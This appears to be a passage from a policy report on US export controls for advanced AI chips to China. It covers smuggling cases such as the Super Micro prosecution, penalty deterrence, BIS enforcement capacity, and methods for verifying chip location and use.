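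US approval does not guarantee delivery. Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away in January. The policy also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants its chips. If the company requests H200s for Shanghai, BIS can consider the request on its merits, but if its Malaysian subsidiary requests the same chips, BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense for supervision, because shipments under the new policy must pass through an American laboratory and come with a list of certain remote users, but it is still strange that a Chinese company can get approval more easily for chips in China than in Malaysia.

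Legal sales may also reduce smuggling. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the smugglers' customers came back. Rental probably has a similar effect, since a company that can lawfully use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. If so, the new limits on rental could push some Chinese companies back towards smugglers. A later fall in smuggling might also be due to generous licensing more than to better enforcement.

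## What firms must know and which penalties deter

People who smuggle AI chips to China break US export rules, but the companies that designed, built and first sold the chips often do not. Whether the US government can punish those companies depends largely on what they knew, or had reason to know, about where the chips were going. Even a very large penalty deters only people who might have to pay it.

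### What counts as knowledge

Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a seller ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. A distributor that reads an email naming the real buyer in Shanghai has actual knowledge. If its customer gives a freight company's warehouse as the final address and won't say who will use the servers, the distributor may have reason to know, which also counts as knowledge.

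BIS calls such warning signs red flags, and its know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lists more than two dozen. They include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a buyer that declines routine installation or offers cash for an item so expensive that most buyers would need a loan. A seller can generally take the customer's word without checking it, but must investigate if there is a red flag. If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait, because if it ships anyway, BIS may conclude that it knew.

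These rules could tempt companies to avoid finding out. BIS therefore tells them not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods will go, and it usually treats such a policy as grounds for a heavier penalty. But the ban covers only information that would reach the company in the normal course of business, so a company that has always asked few questions is probably safer than one that asks many and then mishandles the answers.

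Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip design tools, had plenty of information and mishandled it. In February 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. Cadence kept selling to Central South CAD Center, which was another name for the university. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on NYU's compliance blog, lists the clues. The customer's address closely matched one on the Chinese university's campus, and Cadence's technical staff had installed hardware there. Finance staff had found no internet presence or credit history for the customer.

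Cadence's only export control officer apparently did not know any of this. But BIS combined what employees in sales, engineering, finance and other departments knew and treated it as the company's knowledge. Cadence also had a letter from the customer promising that no forbidden user was involved, but the letter did not protect Cadence because there were so many red flags. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $140 million, including a $95 million penalty from BIS.

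Knowledge here means knowledge of the facts, and ignorance of the law is no defence. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, knew it was helping to supply a factory belonging to SMIC, a Chinese chip maker on the Entity List. BIS fined Exyte even though the subsidiary did not realise that American rules applied when a distributor inside China delivered the goods.

### How liability thins out along the supply chain

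Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to their products after a reseller sells them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server builder, which sells servers to a distributor. The distributor supplies a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells to a front company. The reseller has dealt with the front company and may have visited its office. The distributor knows only what the reseller tells it about the front company, and Nvidia may never have heard of the reseller or the front company. The companies that could pay a large fine therefore tend to know the least. The reseller knows the most but may have few assets and no presence in the United States.

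The reseller is liable too, and so is anyone who later moves or services the servers knowing they were exported illegally. BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but the fine is difficult to collect if the reseller has no assets in the United States and does not need American supplies.

Chinese law may make it harder for exporters to learn about their customers. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, told Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, that exporters used to be able to make Chinese distributors disclose the full names of their end users. In May 2026, Beijing told companies to ignore some American sanctions, and he now expects more distributors to refuse. An exporter would normally treat a refusal as a red flag, but an honest distributor might also refuse for fear of breaking Chinese law.

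### The Super Micro prosecution

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the smugglers had help from inside the company that built the servers. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior executive and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Each faced one count of conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

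The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The men and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, and put thousands of non-working copies of the servers in warehouses for inspectors to find.

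The $2.5 billion often reported as the size of this smuggling scheme is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' announcement gives a figure for only part of what went to China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, so the total was probably well above $510 million, but their announcement does not show that it reached $2.5 billion. The company's purchases provided one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

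Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment had accused him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Patel (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and in March prosecutors described him as a fugitive.

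Other governments have also opened cases. David Prior (2026) reported in August that Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people over an alleged scheme to export AI servers. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and has complained that Super Micro has given little help, which the company disputes.

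Super Micro is not a defendant in the American case. It says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, and according to the indictment, the smugglers deceived its compliance staff. But under BIS's guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and Liaw was far more senior than the salespeople and technicians at Cadence. Super Micro could reply that Liaw hid the truth from it, but it received the revenue from the sales. A civil penalty looks more plausible than a criminal conviction, because American courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew to prove a company's knowledge, but not to prove its intent.

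### Whether the buyer should have alerted Nvidia

The buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that said it was building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to put the servers. The servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space, and a project that large would have attracted attention because all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running.

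BIS had also told the industry to look for this problem. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips it orders. BIS advised suppliers to get written confirmation and, ideally, to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It recommended extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, and OBON would have needed ten times that threshold.

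Nvidia rejects the criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said. The company argued that a startup may reasonably buy servers before it has data centre space, because it can use them to raise money, including for that space. It added that American companies follow the law as it is, not as their critics would like it to be.

Nvidia also has some stronger legal arguments. BIS published the guidance on 13 May 2025, when OBON had been buying servers since 2024 and the $510 million in shipments were almost over. The older list of red flags covered customers with little business background, but it did not mention data centre capacity. OBON's orders also went to Super Micro, and a company has to investigate only red flags in information it receives. Even if Nvidia had asked for confirmation that OBON had the space, the people who allegedly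 forged OBON's other records could have forged that too.

Nvidia's point about startups explains why a buyer that lacks space is not necessarily a smuggler, but a red flag does not have to prove smuggling to justify asking questions. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips appear, so a genuine company about to spend $2.5 billion would normally have a lease or a construction contract to show its supplier. Super Micro had the clearest duty to ask for one. When it audited OBON's purchases in August 2025, it went to a rented warehouse. Even if the servers there had been real, Super Micro should have asked why they were not running in a data centre.

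How much Nvidia should have done depends on what it knew about OBON at the time, which is still unclear. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia about the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, but regards the company as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. On 1 December Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Even if that is true, Nvidia could still have had knowledge under BIS's definition, which can cover a seller that was aware of a high probability of diversion but did not quite believe it was happening.

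### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it earns. A violation is deterred when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. The maximum civil fine under US export rules is normally twice the value of the transaction, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

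Suppose a company can sell $10 million worth of servers illegally and half of that is profit. It gains $5 million and risks a fine of $20 million. The fine deters the sale if

p > 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

If profit were only 10% of the price, a 5% chance of punishment would be enough to deter smuggling. Very profitable smuggling is therefore hard to deter with fines based on the size of the sale.

Delay weakens the fine further. Applied Materials paid its penalty more than three years after the last illegal shipment. If the company in the example expects to pay after four years and can earn 10% a year on its money until then, a $20 million fine costs it only about $13.7 million in today's money. The chance of punishment needed to deter it then rises to about 37%.

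Nobody knows the actual chance of being caught and fined. Epoch AI roughly guessed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of chip smuggling. That would be just enough to deter the sale in the first example if every detected case ended in the maximum fine, but many do not. If only half did, the chance would be about 12%, and the fine would deter only sales with a profit below about 25%.

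Established companies also risk losing more than the fine. BIS can bar them from receiving American goods, as it did with ZTE, and they may lose customers and investors. A company that expects to be in business for decades may obey the rules even if the chance of a fine is low.

#### Shell companies and people beyond arrest

None of this applies to a company that its owners plan to abandon. Suppose a shell company makes $5 million on the same illegal sale, sends $4.9 million abroad and leaves $100,000 in its account. The law may allow a fine of $20 million, but BIS can collect only the $100,000, so the owners keep $4.9 million even if punishment is certain. Raising the maximum fine would not help, because BIS still could not collect more than the company has left.

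Several alleged smugglers used companies of this kind. ALX Solutions, a California company, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later shipped, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Another group allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. The scheme received nearly $4 million from China.

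Prison is a better threat against the people behind a shell company, because they cannot escape it by abandoning the company. But p is then the chance of arrest, which is close to zero for a dealer who stays in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Some people outside China are also hard to reach. The United States arrested Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, when he was in the country, but it did not arrest Chang, who is also Taiwanese. Indictments can still make people like Chang afraid to travel, and their own governments may prosecute them, as Taiwan's case shows.

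Deterrence also depends on how likely smugglers think they are to be punished. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes court records containing messages between two business partners accused of planning to send Nvidia chips to China. Matthew Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch describing the business as "lucrative", with millions to be made on each order. His partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, told him to remove every mention of China in case the government noticed. When Kelly answered that they had already told other people, Zheng wrote that nobody could use talk as evidence against them. Both men knew about the law, but Zheng seems to have underestimated the risk. A longer maximum sentence would probably not have corrected that, though seeing similar people go to prison might have.

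### The record fines

BIS has imposed much larger fines since 2025, mostly on established companies. In February 2026 it settled with Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, for about $252.5 million. Between November 2020 and July 2022, the company had used its South Korean subsidiary to make or attempt 56 shipments of ion implanters to SMIC without the required licences. The shipments were worth about $126 million. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to alter its electrical properties. BIS rejected the company's argument that finishing the machines in South Korea made them foreign, because the company had begun building them in the United States.

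The fine was twice the value of the shipments, which was the legal maximum, and it was the second-largest civil penalty BIS had ever imposed. The company must also carry out two audits, and if it breaks the settlement within three years, BIS can cut off its export privileges. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

If half the revenue from the shipments was profit, Applied Materials would have earned $63 million on them and paid four times as much in fines. But the company feared that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to Kharon's account of the settlement. A supplier that keeps a customer happy can also expect later orders, so a fine based only on the illegal sales can be smaller than what the company hoped to gain.

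Exyte's case was much smaller. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* describes 13 alleged violations in 2021 and 2022, involving about 884 items such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters. None of the items was advanced enough to need a licence for most buyers. They were worth about $2.85 million in total, so the $1.5 million fine was only 53% of their value. If a deliberate violation earned a profit of 50% of the items' value, a fine at that rate would deter it only if the chance of punishment were at least about 95%.

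Exyte's violation was apparently a mistake, though, and the company reported it voluntarily. BIS has good reason to fine such companies less, since it might otherwise never learn of their violations. Lower fines make each violation cheaper, but they can also increase the number that BIS discovers.

The fine on Applied Materials seems better suited to deterring companies that weigh penalties against profits. Fisher-Owens thinks the fine reflects a belief that large companies give small penalties little attention, and he noted that BIS had mentioned the company's multibillion-dollar revenue in the settlement documents.

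### What BIS's staff and budget allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that fines and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large cases explain much of the increase. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal year 2025 and imposed $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence's $95 million penalty made up almost 90% of that total, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each.

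The number of people punished matters more for smuggling. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but these covered every kind of export case, including guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. These cases involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, so a few defendants may account for a lot of smuggling. Still, 17 defendants is few for a trade that has probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

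Charging more people would take more investigators. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by $44 million, or 23%, which implies a total of roughly $235 million. That covers licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement, and it is less than a tenth of what OBON spent on servers. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which Gerut writes would double the export-control workforce. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS short of resources, partly because its technology is outdated.

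More money would also take time to have an effect. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such cases, told Gerut that most take years to develop, so an investigation that starts now may not produce charges for several years. New staff could increase the chance of punishment sooner by stopping goods in transit. BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal year 2025. A seizure punishes even the owners of a shell company, because they lose the goods they paid for.

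### Whether large fines reach the smugglers

The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that its stronger enforcement in 2025 was restoring deterrence. This is plausible for established companies. A toolmaker that reads about the Applied Materials case now knows that assembling its machines in South Korea will not take them outside US law, and that a mistake about this can bring a penalty of twice the value of the sale.

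Smugglers can learn much less from these cases. By May 2026, according to Gerut's count, BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for sending chip technology to China. Applied Materials and Cadence accounted for more than 90% of that total. Both companies sold their own products to customers they dealt with directly and had assets the US government could reach. Neither case involved a front company buying AI chips to smuggle.

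Large fines could still affect smugglers indirectly by making legitimate sellers more careful. Kelly and Zheng's alleged partner, Tommy Shad English, placed an order for 750 servers worth $170 million in October 2023, with Thai companies posing as the buyers. The order failed because of one company's compliance checks, and so did a later attempt to buy 500 servers. A careful seller can therefore stop a large purchase without the government having to find the smugglers. But the first order failed almost two years before Cadence's settlement, so the recent fines cannot have prompted the checks that stopped it.

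A smuggler turned away by one seller can try another. Fines could plausibly make all the large distributors and server builders stricter, because there are only a few of them, but there are many small resellers, and some may expect BIS never to investigate them. Stricter checks at the large firms might therefore push smugglers towards smaller purchases through resellers, which would raise the smugglers' costs without stopping them.

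In the OBON case, Super Micro had a compliance team and sent auditors, yet prosecutors say a board member, Liaw, helped deceive them. Fear of a corporate fine would not necessarily have stopped Liaw, if he is guilty, because the company would have paid most of it, but it might have led other directors to examine more closely a customer that brought in 5% of revenue.

No one has yet tested this with a very large fine on a server builder. If BIS brought a civil case against Super Micro over the $510 million worth of servers and won, it could fine the company up to twice their value, or just over $1 billion. A fine that large would give every other server builder a strong reason to check whether its customers had somewhere to install the servers.

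## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Before a sale, a server builder can ask whether its customer has a building for the servers. After the sale, someone has to check whether the servers are there. A monitor may want to know where a chip is, who controls it or what it computes, and answering one question doesn't answer the others. For example, an H100 may be in the Malaysian data centre its buyer declared while a company in Shanghai uses it to train a model.

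### What each rule needs to know

A monitor enforcing the ban on unlicensed shipments to China only needs to know where the chips are. The Entity List and the rules on Chinese subsidiaries depend on who holds the chips and who owns the holder. The November 2026 limit on rented computing power depends on who the remote customers are and how much capacity they have. That limit's exclusion for recommender systems and the controls on military uses both depend on what the chips compute, which is harder to observe than where they are or who uses them.

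Agreements between states differ in the same way. Checking a cap on the number of AI chips in a country requires knowing how many chips there are and where they are, whereas checking a cap on the size of training runs requires answers to all three questions.

Congress has given the most attention to location checks, but these would miss a large part of the problem because every chip that China rents abroad could pass one. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such chips supply two fifths of China's AI computing power.

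Information also has to lead to action. In 1986, MITI knew from its price reports which chip makers were selling too cheaply, but the cheap sales continued for months.

### The available methods

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The table lists the main ones. The auditors it mentions are independent firms that BIS would accredit, although no accreditation system exists yet.

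| Method | Steps | Who can do it | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Pick chips at random; match licences, invoices and customs filings with carrier and warehouse records | BIS, exporter or auditor | Papers that companies already hold | Forged papers; resale to firms that will not share records |
| Site inspection | Study the inventory; visit; test a sample of machines; photograph and report | BIS or auditor | The building and its inventory | Staged equipment; too few inspectors; refusal of entry |
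| Video inspection | Install fixed cameras, or direct staff who carry one; compare the pictures with records | BIS or auditor | A live feed, and entry to install fixed cameras | Faked video |
| Random return requests | Pick serial numbers; have the owner send in those chips; examine and return them | BIS or auditor, with the owner | Temporary possession of a few chips | No full register of chips; false serial numbers |
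| Delay-based location check | Send the chip a signal; time its signed reply | Chip maker, with exporters or users | A network connection to the chip | Chips that are offline; stolen keys; compromised servers |
| Customer checks | Collect details of owners, sites and intended use; compare them with US lists | Exporter or auditor | Company documents and public registers | Hidden owners; changes after the sale |
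| Audit of customer checks | Compare the exporter's files with its licences and shipments; review risky cases | Auditor and BIS | The exporter's customer files | Customers whom the exporter leaves out |
| Audit of rented capacity | Collect usage logs and bills; add up each customer's share; report twice a year | Cloud company, then BIS or auditor | Confidential customer records | False logs; customers who use several providers |

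Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections, return requests and delay-based checks as highly effective, document tracing as weak, and the other methods as somewhere in between. These ratings are their judgements. Nobody has yet tried the newer methods on real smugglers.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at a site, since otherwise they can only count the ones they find. With a list, they do not have to examine every chip. If a share m of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

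1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 30 will discover this 96% of the time. If only 1% are missing, they will discover it 26% of the time, and would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. Sampling will therefore usually catch a buyer that has sent away much of its order, but will often miss one that sells only a few chips.

The formula works only if inspectors can recognise a genuine chip, and smugglers have deceived inspectors with staged equipment. Inspectors should therefore choose the machines themselves, check that they work and, where possible, verify each chip's identity electronically while it is running, because a label is not enough proof. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to get the names of the company's representatives in advance and check their credentials on arrival.

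Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors some of this material with cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. A data centre could have similar cameras, each within view of another. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry one and follow an auditor's instructions. The main danger is that software can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor should make requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as to open a particular server. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary commercial camera that can prove its identity, but they could not confirm that it also records the time and place.

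All these inspections can miss chips that were never declared. An inspector could find all 5,000 declared chips in a data centre and learn nothing about another 5,000 in an undeclared warehouse. The IAEA discovered this weakness in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency now draws on a much wider range of information about each country.

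Return requests would let BIS check chips without visiting them. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. Two days is long enough to fly a chip in from another country, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier, whose records would show where the parcel started. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Requests could be more disruptive for Nvidia's newer racks, where technicians may have to remove several linked chips at once.

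### Timing a chip's reply

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. In a delay-based check, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known location) sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The signature proves which chip replied, and because the number is random, the chip could not have prepared the reply earlier.

The server also measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the chip is d kilometres away, the signal covers at least 2d kilometres on the way there and back, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds means that

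2d ≤ 300t, and therefore d ≤ 150t

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore is checking a chip that should be in a Malaysian data centre just across the border. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there needs at least 2,600 ÷ 150 ≈ 17 milliseconds. A reply from Hainan, a Chinese island province about 2,000 kilometres away, needs at least 13. If the chip replies in 2 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the server and cannot be in either place. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, and the check does not show which.

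A slow reply rules out very little. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes both Singapore and nearly all of China. Even a chip next door to the server can reply slowly if the network is congested. Because delays can only make a reply later, the server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest result. A single 2-millisecond reply shows that the chip is near the server, however slow the others were. If every reply is slow, or none arrives, BIS has a reason to send an inspector but no proof of smuggling.

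The time the chip takes to sign its reply also matters. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the server does not allow for it, the possible distance grows by 1,500 kilometres. Basing the limit on the speed of light, at 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, prevents an owner from using an unusually fast connection to make a distant chip look closer than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a limit based on fibre would use 100 kilometres per millisecond. That would give a smaller circle, but an owner whose connection was faster than ordinary fibre could get around it.

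Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider key theft the main security problem with this check, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can use another machine to respond in its place. The check also cannot detect chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off, so BIS would need a register of which chips should be responding.

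Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is tiny beside Nvidia's profits. Their figures come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works. A separate cost-benefit analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended combining them with a small number of visits. This seems sensible, since inspectors can use timed replies to clear most honest owners cheaply and then visit the rest.

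### Checking customers and their computing

Before a sale, the exporter checks the customer by collecting its registered name, owners, directors, data centre addresses and intended use, then comparing them with the US government's lists of restricted parties. Specialised software can search company registers for hidden links, but only if its data are complete. An auditor can later confirm that the exporter did these checks properly. BIS could also automatically compare the exporter's shipments with the exporter's customer files, which would reveal a large buyer with no file.

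Finding out what customers do with the chips is harder. An exporter can check whether the declared use fits the buyer's business. For example, an order for thousands of chips from a small biology laboratory should prompt questions. But a front company with a plausible business would pass this check.

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, US rules did not directly regulate rented computing power, so they treated audits of it as an idea for the future. The November 2026 rule has made such audits useful now. They propose calculating each customer's use as

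operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the customer actually achieves. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. The November rule is easier to audit than this formula suggests, because its limit of 12 million TPP concerns capacity. An auditor only has to add up the chips that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, without measuring how hard they work. But the auditor must still identify every customer with a Chinese parent, and cannot see what the same customers rent elsewhere unless cloud companies share information.

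The exclusion for recommender systems has no such shortcut, because bills and logs do not show what the chips computed.

Published models have recently also provided evidence of which chips their developers used. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the type of chip affects their arrangement. Will Depue, an American researcher, found that traces of this pattern can survive training, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. He identified traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. This is strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, and obtaining it required no cooperation from them. It does not show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia, and the method works only on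 published models.

### Who may inspect on foreign soil

American officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre on their own authority. Under international law, a state can carry out official investigations on another state's territory only with that state's consent. BIS can make inspection a condition of a licence, but the condition binds only the companies involved, and the host government can still refuse to let the inspectors work.

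Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts adding a foreign company to its Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check on the company for 60 days. Sellers then face extra paperwork and can no longer use exceptions to the licence rules for that company. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry had allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them. The policy seems to have worked on China at that time, although it punishes companies for their government's decision.

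Inspectors also need consent from the country where the chips are installed. After the joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, the Singaporean authorities did not find enough evidence to charge the executive whom officials had questioned, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore. Inspectors could find invoices and emails there, but they would have needed permission from the countries where the chips were installed to count them.

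A private inspector has no official powers but can visit any site the customer agrees to open, usually because the sales contract requires it. This avoids much of the diplomacy, but local law can still obstruct inspections. In China, a company that admits an auditor working for BIS may be breaking rules against helping to carry out foreign measures that Beijing has declared improper.

### Officials, sellers and auditors

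BIS is the most credible inspector because it has nothing to gain from the sale, can consult confidential export filings and can punish violations. But it has far too few people to visit every data centre.

Sellers have more staff near their customers and know the machines better. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify how they use them and to accept in-person inspections. But Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these visits to local salespeople, GZERO Media reports, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. Even an honest salesperson has a reason to accept a weak explanation, because reporting that 500 servers are missing could lose them a customer and a bonus, while accepting the explanation does them no harm unless someone else investigates. A seller could reduce this conflict of interest by sending staff whose pay does not depend on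 sales, but the company would still profit from the customer's next order.

Accredited auditors could do far more visits than BIS and would not earn money from selling chips. But if exporters choose and pay them, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. BIS could limit this by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious problems. This would take fewer staff than inspecting every site. Auditors could not fine anyone, so BIS would have to act on their reports.

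### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Using it was optional. On 30 November 2026, the day before its CEO, Jensen Huang, appeared before lawmakers, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

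CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. This is a small fraction of the total, since Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. The new requirement will add many more, but buyers other than neoclouds do not have to install the software.

The tool also sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Its value will come from comparing its results with sales records. If a company bought 1,000 chips and the software finds 600, an auditor can demand to know where the other 400 are. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were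 ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If someone had made such a comparison, it could have revealed within weeks of delivery that the servers were missing.

Nvidia is also appointing a chief compliance officer. It first said the officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later it said the officer would also report to Huang, the chief executive. John Busenbark, a management professor, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". That may be too harsh when Nvidia has not yet hired anyone, but the officer may have to stop a profitable sale, which would be easier to do without reporting to the chief executive.

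### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act is in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act and will probably become law with it. When its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that of course it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since decided to require its own tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain.

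The bill has become more flexible. The original Senate version, published by U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips. The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June, allows a year and accepts several alternatives:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all its chips are accounted for;
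- timed replies to a landmark server;
- any other method that the department finds reliable.

A data centre run by Microsoft could therefore comply by certifying that it still controls its chips, without using tracking software. The June text also lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would provide the register that most of the other methods need. Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes to the bill before agreeing to include it. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and becomes law this month, the requirement may not take effect until December 2027.

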